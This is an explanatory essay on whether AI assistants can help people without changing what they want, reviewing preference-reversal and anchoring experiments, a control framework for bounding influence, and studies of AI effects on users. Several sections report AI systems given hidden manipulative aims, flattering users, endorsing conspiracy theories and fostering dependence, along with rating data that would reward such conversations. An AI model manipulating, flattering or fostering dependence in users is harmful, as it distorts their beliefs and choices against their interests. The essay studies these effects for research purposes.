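An assistant could avoid all these disputes if it could help people without affecting what they want. This might be possible if the trainee lawyer already had goals that stayed the same while the assistant served them, but that fits badly with fifty years of experiments on small choices. It might also be possible if her goals were developing on their own and the assistant didn't interfere, but that depends on knowing how they would have developed if the assistant had done nothing.

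### When the question shapes the answer

A safer bet offers a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. A riskier bet offers a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Someone who would rather play the safer bet should also want more money to give it up than to give up the riskier one.

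Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had 173 students choose between a safer and a riskier bet in several pairs and, about an hour later, name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Most of them, 127, put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Students rated the strength of their preferences at about 3 on a four-point scale, whether or not they later reversed them, so they weren't close to indifferent.

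Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods to price bets and to choose between them. To price a bet they like, people start from the amount they could win and lower it to allow for the odds, but not by enough. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, and the odds matter more.

In a smaller experiment, 14 students played for real money and made each decision three times. In a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student chose the safer bet every time but finally priced it at 400 points and the riskier one at 550. An experimenter could sell him the riskier bet for 550, let him swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for 400. He would have lost 150 points and own neither bet, and the experimenter could repeat the trades. The experimenters interviewed 11 of the 14 students about such reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion,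 and three did so only after hearing how they could lose points in this way. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

People can reverse their preferences even when their own money is at stake. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, set up a similar game in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 people, including seven casino dealers, played with chips they had bought. When the bets were favourable, players chose the safer of two bets 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81 percent) they then priced the riskier one higher. When they chose the riskier bet, they priced the safer one higher 10 percent of the time.

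Economists have argued ever since about whether people with stable preferences could produce such reversals by making mistakes. Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected this explanation in 1971 because the version that best fit their data predicted equal numbers of reversals in each direction. But in their first experiment, 42.5 percent of all responses were reversals of the expected kind and 3.1 percent were of the opposite kind. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010), in *Preference Reversals*, later reanalysed existing experiments and found that when payments gave people a reason to answer truthfully, stable preferences plus error explained the results as well as any model could. So some of the instability may disappear when people have good reason to say what they want.

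### Prices from nowhere

Anchoring experiments test whether an irrelevant number can affect how much people value something. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers and said whether they would buy each product for that many dollars. They then stated the most they would pay for each, knowing they might have to buy something at a price based on their answers. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

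Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues explain both results by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices. If a student would accept any price from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine, she may say yes or no to $25 by chance. Once she says yes, she must value the better wine at more than $25 to be consistent. Her later answers are orderly because they follow from the first, which was partly arbitrary.

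The students might just not have known what keyboards were worth, so to rule this out, Ariely and colleagues used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price and which people could hear before valuing it. They asked some participants whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50. On average, the first group then wanted about 40 cents to listen to further noises, and the second about 60.

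Later studies have found smaller effects or none. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) compares the original study with a close replication from 2012 by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, which found no effect for any of its six products. Students with the highest numbers offered 3.46 times as much for the keyboard as those with the lowest in the original study, but 0.92 times as much in the replication. When Yoon and colleagues ran the experiment with 116 students, the ratio was 1.32, and across all the products an extra dollar in the anchor raised offers by about 19 cents. They varied how they recruited students and where the number came from, but neither explained why earlier results had differed so much. They also report that another team failed to replicate the noise experiment, and that studies of real purchases have found weak effects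 or none.

Reviews that combine many studies also suggest that the early results were too large. Maniadis, in *Anchoring in economics*, describes an analysis of 53 studies of what people would pay or accept, which found a moderate effect overall and larger effects for anchors that weren't random. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers anchoring more broadly, finds a large effect even after correcting for publication bias, but a reduced or absent one when the anchor is a random number. The difference between random and non-random anchors matters for assistants, because nobody would regard a course that an assistant picked for her as random. But Yoon and colleagues found that anchors had more effect when they covered more of the range of prices people would consider anyway. If suggestions work similarly, an assistant would have little success steering the trainee toward deep-sea diving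 and more success with nursing, which she already reads about.

People can even be wrong about what they have just chosen. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches, and some of their explanations mentioned features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness and later found similar results with jam and tea in a supermarket. In a 2014 study of faces, participants who had been handed the photograph they rejected became more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again.

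An assistant with a long memory could have this effect by accident. If it misread an old message and told the trainee, "You said you'd prefer a job with patients," she might accept this, think of reasons for it and be more inclined toward nursing afterwards.

### From keyboards to careers

These experiments involved bets worth a few dollars and the faces of strangers, not choices people would organise their lives around. Even so, many of the participants' preferences held up. Anchors changed how much students would pay for the keyboard and the trackball, but hardly ever which one they valued more. Similarly, someone may be sure she wants to live near her mother without being able to put a price on it.

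Preferences also seem easier to change when they are weak or uncertain. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people tend to like an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preferences were of this kind. The trainee's wish to look after people may go back to childhood, and if so, a suggestion is unlikely to alter it much. But her ranking of nursing against law is new, and could easily depend on how the assistant raises the subject.

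A lasting goal may have had an arbitrary start. Suppose a student went into law because a firm happened to recruit at her university. She then took the firm's preferred courses, rented a flat near its office and made friends there. Her choices would look like those of someone who had always wanted to be a lawyer. Research on anchoring gives a reason not to infer from this consistency that she wanted to be one before the firm recruited her, although it doesn't show that her commitment is shallow now.

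The experiments are more directly useful as a warning about how to ask people what they want. An assistant could ask the trainee which career she would choose and, on another day, how large a pay cut she would take to be a nurse. If she chooses nursing but wouldn't give up £500 a year for it, she may be like the students who chose one bet and put a higher price on the other. The mismatch is a reason to treat her goal as unsettled and to tell her that her answers conflict, and the assistant shouldn't pick whichever answer suits its forecast.

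### Silence as a standard

Help might at least leave a person's development alone, even if it can't leave every preference as it was. Under the inaction baseline, an assistant is neutral if the person ends up wanting what she would have wanted had the assistant done nothing.

The difficulty is that "nothing" could mean several things. Suppose that if the assistant shows the trainee nursing courses, there is a 50 percent chance that she applies for one within a year. Its influence depends on the comparison, as these invented figures show:

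| What would have happened instead | Chance that she applies | Influence of showing the courses |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant says nothing about nursing but keeps running her calendar | 20% | +30 points |
| She switches the assistant off today | 30% | +20 points |
| She never had an assistant | 35% | +15 points |
| She sees a good careers adviser | 50% | None |

Kanwal and Tran accept that the right comparison depends on the setting. Some cases may call for comparison with minimal intervention, while an AI tutor might be compared with a human one. This is sensible, but someone has to decide what kind of help or neglect counts as normal before anyone can measure influence.

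Once a person relies on the assistant, it influences her even when it stays silent about a possible goal. For the trainee, an assistant that says nothing about nursing still reminds her of the firm's networking dinner and puts the senior partner's emails at the top of her inbox. Even switching a system off can change people. Kanwal and Tran describe a randomised study, carried out before the 2018 American elections, in which people who lost access to Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater wellbeing. For someone who has used a system for years, going without it is also a change in her surroundings, and it needn't return her to the person she would have been if she had never used it.

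The trainee is also influenced by other people. If the assistant doesn't mention nursing, she will still hear from recruiters, colleagues and advertisers, most of whom want something from her. A defender of the baseline can fairly answer that the assistant isn't responsible for what they do, just as a friend who keeps quiet about someone's career hasn't steered him into it, even if his boss then does. This seems right about blame, but the baseline was supposed to be neutral, and it isn't if recruiters and advertisers help determine the trainee's path.

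The path a person would have taken without help is sometimes a bad baseline. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparing a system with no intervention, though useful for limiting manipulation, is not enough when a person's existing path reflects discrimination, addiction or violence. The hospital cleaner who gave up on nursing at seventeen is a milder case. An assistant that leaves her development as it would have been also leaves in place the effects of her poor options.

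The baseline can still be useful. Developers could give each group of users a different version of inaction and measure the assistant's effect against each one. If the effect is small in every comparison, they don't need to decide which version is correct. If the effect varies as much as it does in the table, they should say which comparison they used and why.

### Governing how preferences develop

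Kanwal and Tran would govern how preferences develop rather than aim for neutrality. They first divide preferences into four layers. Short-term wants are for comfort, pleasure or relief, such as the trainee's wish to leave the office before nine. Instrumental goals are means to an outcome, such as passing her next exam. Her identity includes longer-term commitments about who she is, such as being a lawyer. Her values are broader still, such as security or caring for others.

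The layers can conflict. Someone may seek a higher income to support her family, then find that the extra hours keep her away from them. An assistant that considered only her instrumental goal would help her work more. Kanwal and Tran think it should help her revise that goal to serve her underlying commitment to her family.

They then treat alignment as a control problem, in which a system acts step by step on something that keeps changing:

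(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Here x is the state of the world, θ is the person's layered preferences, and b is her beliefs. The system's action is a, and m is how it presents information or asks for her views. The formula gives the probability of each possible combination of next x, θ and b, given the current values of all five variables.

Carroll and colleagues' model combines beliefs and preferences in one cognitive state. Separating them lets a developer distinguish correcting the trainee's false belief about nurses' pay from changing how much she cares about pay. Separating a from m also shows whether an influence comes from the AI or its designers. For example, the AI may decide to show her a course, while its designers decide that suggestions arrive as notifications at 11 p.m.

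The system tries to improve the person's wellbeing, which it can only estimate, within five limits:

| Limit | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Total conflict between her layers of preference stays below a set level. |
| Reflective endorsement | When she looks back at the end, her dissatisfaction with what happened stays below a set level. |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay within a set distance of the path they would have taken under a baseline, at each step and in total. |
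| Epistemic integrity | The system isn't expected to add to factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences. |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open. |

Bounded influence is the closest of these to a replacement for neutrality. Let π be the system's policy and π₀ the baseline policy. The influence at time t is the distance between the preferences that the person would be expected to have under each:

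Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

Kanwal and Tran require Δ(t) to stay below a maximum at every step and its sum over all steps to stay within a budget B.

This budget counts a single lasting change again every week. Suppose the trainee's interest in nursing would stay at 40 out of 100 under the baseline. In the first week the assistant tells her something true about nursing that raises it to 45, where it stays, and the assistant never mentions nursing again. Δ is 5 every week, so with a budget of 100 the assistant reaches its limit in week 20 and exceeds it in week 21. Over a long enough period, the budget therefore forbids any lasting change, including a welcome one.

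The limit on each step is also meant to control how fast preferences change, but it only restricts how far they are from the baseline. A maximum of 10 allows a jump of 9 points in a single day but forbids a drift of 11 points over ten years. Limiting how much the gap grows from one step to the next would control speed. Because the formula compares expected preferences, it can also miss large effects that cancel out. An assistant equally likely to make the trainee devoted to law or to nursing might leave her expected preference where it was, although either result would be a big change. Comparing the whole range of likely outcomes would catch this.

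Inner coherence has a different weakness. The easiest way to end an inner conflict is often to give something up. The cleaner stopped feeling torn when she decided that nurses have miserable lives, much as the fox decided the grapes were sour. The trainee may need to feel torn for a year while she finds out what she values in nursing, and a system that strictly limits inner conflict might discourage her from trying.

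Kanwal and Tran present their equations as a sketch and leave open the baseline, the size of each limit and how to measure distances between preferences. People disagree about neutrality on these same questions. The framework doesn't settle them, but developers who used it would have to write down their answers. Kanwal and Tran also suggest that requirements should depend on how much influence a system has. An app that recommends one film a week could use a much simpler model than an assistant that reads someone's email for years.

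### Preferences tested by living with them

Another response is to look for preferences that are well-founded enough to guide a helper, even if they weren't formed in isolation. *Agentic preferences* (Fabian and Dold, 2022) takes this approach in defending some nudges. In its account, a person starts with some idea of who she wants to be, acts on it, notices how that feels and how others respond, and adjusts. The paper's example is a would-be astronaut who keeps skipping gymnastics training but loves her astrochemistry course. If skipping the training upsets her, perhaps she should try swimming instead. If it doesn't, research on the ground may suit her better. After many such adjustments, what she expects from a choice comes close to what she gets, and her preference has become what Fabian and Dold call agentic.

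Fabian and Dold list seven signs of such a preference. The preference has been through this process of choice, feedback and reflection, it serves some higher goal, and it fits with the person's other preferences in a coherent identity. Acting on it feels about as she expected. She chooses it repeatedly, without much deliberation and without forcing herself. A helper needn't find all seven signs, but should be wary of nudging if very few are present. Fabian and Dold think someone's taste in music will often qualify, but a school-leaver's choice of degree probably won't, because she has had little chance to try the options and learn from them.

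By these signs, the trainee has no agentic preference for nursing, because she has read forty articles but never worked a shift. She may not have one for law either, if she has to force herself into the office each morning. Fabian and Dold's theory would therefore give the assistant little basis for steering her in either direction, but it also suggests that she would benefit from a way to get feedback, such as a day shadowing a nurse, which would teach her more than another forty articles.

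Fabian and Dold reject the view that approval afterwards can justify a nudge, because the nudge may have introduced a bias instead of removing one. For example, researchers have suggested that hotels could reduce food waste by using smaller plates, and reported that guests were just as satisfied. But guests may take plate size as a sign of how much it is polite to eat, so smaller plates could be putting social pressure on people who were not mistaken about how hungry they were. Fabian and Dold would first look for evidence of an agentic preference and of a bias interfering with it. The helper could then compare what people choose without the bias, with the bias, and with both the bias and the nudge. A nudge that works as intended brings people back to what they chose without the bias. Alternatively, the helper could explain the problem and ask for people's agreement beforehand.

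All this assumes that the person already had the preference. Fabian and Dold say that a nudge can affect what someone chooses without affecting the agentic preference underneath, which is plausible for a cafeteria that rearranges its desserts. But an assistant may propose what to try and discuss how it went the whole time the preference is forming. After a year of watching conspiracy videos, Bob might show nearly all seven signs. He watches them every evening without thinking about it, enjoys them as much as he expects to, and has built an identity around them.

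The best protection is feedback that the assistant doesn't control. The assistant can encourage the trainee to see herself as a nurse, but it can't stop her feet from hurting at the end of a twelve-hour shift or make a frightened patient grateful. If she still wants to be a nurse after a month of such shifts, she has tested that preference against experience the assistant didn't arrange. Bob had no such test, because the system that encouraged his interest also supplied everything he used to judge it. The assistant could still influence the trainee's feedback somewhat, for example by sending her to a well-run children's ward and never to an understaffed one.

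### Unavoidable but unequal

Even if no help is neutral, some influences on what people want are better than others. Any conversation affects the other person's mood, but that doesn't excuse someone who sets out to make people miserable. Influences can differ in their purpose, their size and how easily people can undo them.

Suppose two assistants each raise the trainee's interest in nursing by 5 points. One does so by answering her question about pay. The other is trained to get people to enrol, because its developers earn a commission from the nursing school. If the truth about pay made nursing less attractive, the first assistant would still tell her, while the second would find something else to say. Both changes are the same size, so limiting the size of the change can't replace examining what the assistant was trained to achieve.

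The size of an influence still matters, because even a well-meant one can crowd out everything else in a person's life. Reversibility matters too. Someone can cancel a visit to an open day with one message, but they may not be able to get their job back after resigning. A step can also be harder to reverse than it looks. Kanwal and Tran cite research on sunk costs showing that people who have invested in a course of action tend to persist even when stopping would be better. If the assistant gets someone to pay a £300 deposit, they may feel they have to go on, even if they could lose the money without hardship.

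An assistant can also be neutral between outcomes without being neutral in its effects. Suppose it lists two careers, nursing and law, for 1,000 undecided trainees, and 60 percent pick whichever comes first. If nursing is always first, 600 choose nursing and 400 choose law. If the assistant puts nursing first for a random half of them, about 500 will choose each. Neither the assistant nor its developers have then favoured a career, but the order still affects some trainees' choices, so the help isn't neutral in the sense that the inaction baseline was meant to capture.

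Nobody decides what people will want under this approach, so it addresses Pettigrew's worry that someone powerful will do so. It does less to address Raskoff's concern about authorship, because a trainee who becomes a nurse because of the order of a list has still not decided for herself. To do so, she would need time, a reason to look past the first item, and some experience of both careers.

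## What studies find about AI changing people's wants

If an assistant can't avoid influencing its user, it matters how strong the influence is and how long it lasts. An assistant could change what the trainee lawyer believes about nursing, what she picks on one occasion, or what she is working toward five years later. One can change without the others. For example, she might learn that nurses earn more than she thought and still prefer law, or go to an open day because it was in her calendar and never think about it again. Most experiments measure beliefs or single choices, often within minutes of a conversation, so they offer only indirect evidence about lasting goals.

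### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025, looking for what the paper calls disempowerment. A conversation disempowers someone if it makes her beliefs less accurate, moves her value judgments away from values she holds, or leads her to act against those values. Anthropic gives the example of a person deciding whether to quit her job. Claude might mislead her about her suitability for other work, or get her to put pay and job titles above the creative fulfilment she cares about. It might also draft a cover letter that leaves out her real motives, and she might send it unchanged.

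Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user. One model filtered out purely technical conversations, and a larger one rated this potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 percent of the ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

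| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

For value judgments, "moderate" means that the user regularly treats Claude as the judge of right and wrong, and "severe" means that she systematically hands over her moral judgment. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those on education and careers. In most of these cases, people asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and accepted the answer without Claude pressing them. A proactive assistant might behave differently because it doesn't wait to be asked.

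Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential distortion had actually occurred. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations (about 720) and for actions in 0.018 percent (about 270). Some users had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed and had acted on them. Others had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases in which value judgments had shifted. But they could count a case only if the user revealed it in the same conversation, and someone whose values have changed may not notice, or may notice only years later.

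To look for a trend, the researchers used more than 500,000 older conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talk about can't be the whole explanation. Different people may have been giving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Also, as models improve, fewer people have basic errors to complain about, which would make other conversations a larger share of the sample.

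Users gave a thumbs up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to the average rated conversation. Approval fell below average when there were signs that someone's value judgments or actions had actually been distorted, but stayed above average when someone had adopted a false belief. We would expect this if people can regret a message they sent but don't know when they have been misled. The ratings are also a small piece of real evidence for the incentive that Carroll and colleagues describe, because training an assistant on them would reward some of these conversations.

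The incentive may be weaker in practice than the ratings suggest. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model of the kind that developers use in training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. They had Claude write up to 32 replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. The share of disempowering replies did not change much, so the scoring model was not strongly favouring them, but it was not discouraging them either.

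These findings don't show what users went on to want. The researchers read each conversation on its own, without knowing what the person wanted beforehand or would have wanted without Claude. If the trainee asked whether to leave law, and Claude told her to put meaningful work first, the log would show the advice and perhaps her thanks, but not whether she already thought so. The definition is also a problem because it compares a person's judgments with values she already holds. If her goal is open, she may have no settled ranking for Claude to distort, and it isn't obvious how to classify a conversation that settles that ranking under the definition.

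### Advice with a hidden purpose

Experimenters can at least ask people the same question before and after a conversation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask the language model GPT-4o for everyday advice. Some versions of the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or well meant. People could ask, for example, whether to spend more time on their career or on improving their quality of life. Before and after the conversation, those who chose this question rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that overworking can improve life outcomes.

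Across the whole study, the median change was close to zero, but people moved an average of about 16 points in one direction or the other. Some of that movement may be noise, since few people would put a slider in exactly the same place twice. The changes also varied widely between people. Shen and colleagues asked four language models to predict each person's change from the transcript, and the correlations between predicted and real changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, where 1 would be perfect. Giving the models information about the person's background and personality made little consistent difference.

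They also tried several existing methods for detecting manipulative language. Only one, a general rating of persuasiveness, was related to how much people changed their minds, and the correlation was weak (0.14). How manipulative an adviser sounds is therefore a poor guide to how much it influences people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a set of experiments on public policy, finance and health, separately measures how often a model uses manipulative methods and how well they work. It also gives participants in the United States, Britain and India decisions with real stakes, so it measures what people do as well as what they believe.

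*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) built on Shen's experiment to test whether warnings protect people. All 488 participants talked to an adviser with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions. About half also saw on-screen warnings naming the manipulative tactics in the adviser's replies and the aim behind them. Without warnings, people moved an average of 15.3 points toward the belief the adviser was promoting, compared with 3.3 points with warnings. The 12-point difference is half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), which researchers usually call a medium effect.

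The 15.3 points probably overstate the adviser's effect. Smith and colleagues used the eight beliefs that had moved most in the earlier study, then offered participants the topics they had rated lowest for belief and confidence. People who give an unusually low rating tend to give a higher one the next time, whatever happens in between. This would affect both groups equally, so the 12-point difference is more reliable, but it measures the effect of the warnings, not of the adviser. The warnings were also better than any that users could get today, because the software took them from the adviser's own plan. When the researchers had a language model try to identify the tactics from the text alone, its answers hardly matched those of human judges.

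*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) comes closest of these experiments to measuring a change in wants. Participants rated the options in a financial or emotional decision, discussed it with an AI, and rated the options again. Some talked to a neutral assistant and others to one that secretly promoted a harmful option. Compared with the neutral group, people with the manipulative assistants rated the harmful option 0.34 to 0.68 standard deviations higher and the best option 0.54 to 0.84 lower.

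These effects are substantial, but they needn't involve a change of goal. Someone who wants a secure retirement and comes to favour a bad investment may still want security just as much but be wrong about how to get it. If the trainee's assistant told her that nurses rarely work nights, and she then ranked nursing above law, she might drop nursing as soon as she saw a rota full of night shifts. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs only straight after the conversation, as did Smith and colleagues, so neither experiment shows whether the changes lasted.

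Shen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, as evidence that a change of belief can last after someone stops talking to the AI. In a 2026 paper, Costello and others report that language models can also persuade people to believe in conspiracies. An AI might therefore be able to talk Bob into his conspiracy theories or out of them.

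### Drafts and flattery

An assistant can influence people without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that leaned toward one answer. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a later study of predictive text, notes that longer suggestions may have more effect on the opinions people express.

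This gives some support to having the trainee write her own paragraph about why she wants to be a nurse. If the assistant drafts it, she may come to believe the assistant's reasons. But people's views about social media are often loosely held, and a survey right after the writing can't show whether the change is lasting or people just wanted to be consistent with what they had written.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compares the effects of flattering and non-flattering AIs on people who talked to them about a conflict. On the study's rating scales, flattery made people feel 1.08 points more in the right and 0.53 points less willing to repair the conflict. They also trusted the flattering AI more, thought its answers were better, and rated themselves 0.51 points more likely to use it again. If a user is deciding whether to leave a partner or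 a profession, an assistant that keeps agreeing with her could make a passing complaint feel like a settled conviction. However, the experiment measured intentions, which people don't always act on.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) follows people for longer, with 12 sessions over three weeks. Flattering AI made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding over time. If this effect lasts, it could affect a person's goals indirectly. Someone who finds her friends tiring may stop asking them what they think of her plans, and the assistant's opinion would then count for more.

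### Coming to want more of the AI

Two month-long trials come closer to measuring a lasting want, although what people came to want in them was the AI itself.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) began with short experiments. People said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After a five-minute chat, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. The effect appeared even among people who had initially preferred a human.

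In a second part of the study, run with OpenAI, people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Shi and colleagues randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters, or whatever they liked. Before and after the 28 days, they said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
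|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

People could choose both AI and a human. Most would still choose a human, but that share fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent overall. People who talked only about impersonal matters hardly changed, so the shift seems to come from confiding in the AI and not just from using it. But the groups differed noticeably at the start, which Shi and colleagues adjusted for, and the analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Those who kept up a month of personal conversations may have been the ones who enjoyed them.

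This change isn't obviously bad. In the short experiments, people found the AI more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. If they had underestimated it, they may have started to prefer it for the same reason someone starts ordering a dish after trying it and liking it. Advocates of choice on reflection approve of preferences that change because a person has learned something.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern that is harder to explain as learning. The researchers altered the internal workings of a language model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more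 engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who used the warm versions felt 6 points sadder about conversations ending, and at the end of the month their intention to seek AI companionship in future was 5.8 points stronger.

Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of wanting from liking, as happens in some addictions. They classified 23 percent of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person will show this pattern. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and the models that companies released in 2025 were, on average, close to that level.

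Participants' wish to continue grew while their enjoyment faded. This is a problem for an assistant that tries to serve users' later selves, because wanting more of something would usually count as a sign of having been well served by it. The effects were modest, however, and much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues measured intentions at the end of the four weeks, so the study doesn't show how many participants still wanted an AI companion later.

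### Where the effects are small, or welcome

The same trials contain many null results. Four weeks with a warm model had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. In a separate group of 1,506 people, a single conversation had no significant effect on interest in AI companionship a month later. This suggests that the effect of a single suggestion may fade, and that an assistant's influence depends on repetition. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), the updated report by Fang and colleagues on the trial with OpenAI found that neither the type of conversation nor the use of text or voice significantly affected the outcomes it measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they were already doing badly.

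Personal data made less difference than one might fear. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations had almost no effect on how much Kirk's participants liked it or wanted more of it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longer-term study of personalised chatbots, reports that people came to find them more useful and felt closer to them in every condition. We can't infer much from either result about an assistant with access to years of someone's email. An assistant might learn from a month of chats that the trainee is tired of her job, but with her email it might also learn that her mother was a nurse.

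*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain, some of whom discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Of those who had these discussions, 75 percent later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers checked after two weeks, and the rate was still 60 percent for high-stakes advice on severe problems. Following the advice brought no lasting improvement in wellbeing compared with a casual conversation.

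The 75 percent figure shows that people act on AI advice, including advice about careers, where Sharma and colleagues found few worrying conversations. It doesn't measure how much the AI influenced them. Someone who asks an AI whether to update her CV has probably already thought of doing it, and might have done it anyway. People can also follow advice without adopting a new goal.

Some evidence suggests that AI can help people think. In the experiment on financial and emotional decisions, people who talked to the neutral assistant became more likely to identify the best option. Shen and colleagues also describe *DeliberationBench*, in which Hewitt and colleagues compared how language models and deliberative polls change political opinions. In these polls, members of the public receive balanced information and discuss an issue at length. The models and the polls moved opinions in the same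 general directions. If that held for careers, an assistant might bring the trainee closer to what she would decide on reflection. But politics is an easier case, because researchers have records of where deliberation leads on political issues but none for the trainee's choice of profession.

Evidence that AI helps people reach goals they already have is more mixed than AI developers suggest. Researchers added language-model features to a chatbot for people trying to eat better, and the features had little or no effect on users' diet, mood or how much they used the chatbot. Alice's assistant might therefore not change what she eats, whichever of her selves it serves. The AI in all the trials described here only talked, and an assistant that can also book appointments and order food may do better.

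Older research on recommender systems doesn't fill the gap. Researchers often used simulated users and chose how easily those users' tastes would change. Such simulations can reveal an incentive, as Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob does, but they can't show how often real people end up like him. Field experiments involve real people but often change many things at once. For instance, the people who gave up Facebook in 2018 lost their friends' posts and the news along with the recommendations, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the recommendations.

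### A study that could settle it

The research lacks a long study that records people's goals before they use an assistant and follows them alongside a comparison group. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that people's higher-level goals can change a good deal over months, while most methods of evaluating and training AI assume fixed preferences. Long studies are feasible. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes a year-long study of AI use among cancer specialists. It also relates people's reasons for using AI to their problems with it a year later, but such problems are a different outcome from a change in goals.

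A decisive study could recruit people who expect to make a career decision within two years and have never used a proactive assistant. Before using one, they would describe their goals in their own words, rank a list of careers, and say how sure they were. They would also say how much pay they would give up for their favourite, because laboratory work on constructed preferences shows that the option people choose can differ from the one they price highest. Everyone would answer twice, two weeks apart, before using the assistant. People waver without an assistant, as some did repeatedly about who should get a kidney, and researchers would otherwise mistake this for the assistant's effect.

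The researchers would then assign people at random to one of four assistants:

- one that only answers questions;
- one that is proactive about errands but never raises careers;
- one that asks open questions about careers without suggesting any;
- one that suggests a particular career and offers to arrange a visit or find a course.

The first two provide different versions of inaction, so the result wouldn't depend on a single baseline. The questions at the start might set people thinking, so some participants in each group should answer them only at the end.

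The fourth assistant is the most important part of the design. It would list the careers that fit a person's records about equally well, then pick one of them at random. Suppose that nursing and teaching both fit 2,000 of the participants, and that the assistant suggests nursing to half and teaching to the other half. Chance alone would decide who heard about nursing, so any later difference between the halves would come from the suggestion. The invented figures below give the share who want to be nurses:

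| What the suggestion did | After 3 months: nursing / teaching suggested | After 2 years: nursing / teaching suggested |
|---|---|---|
| It wore off | 40% / 20% | 20% / 20% |
| It brought a decision forward | 40% / 20% | 40% / 40% |
| It changed the goal | 40% / 20% | 40% / 20% |

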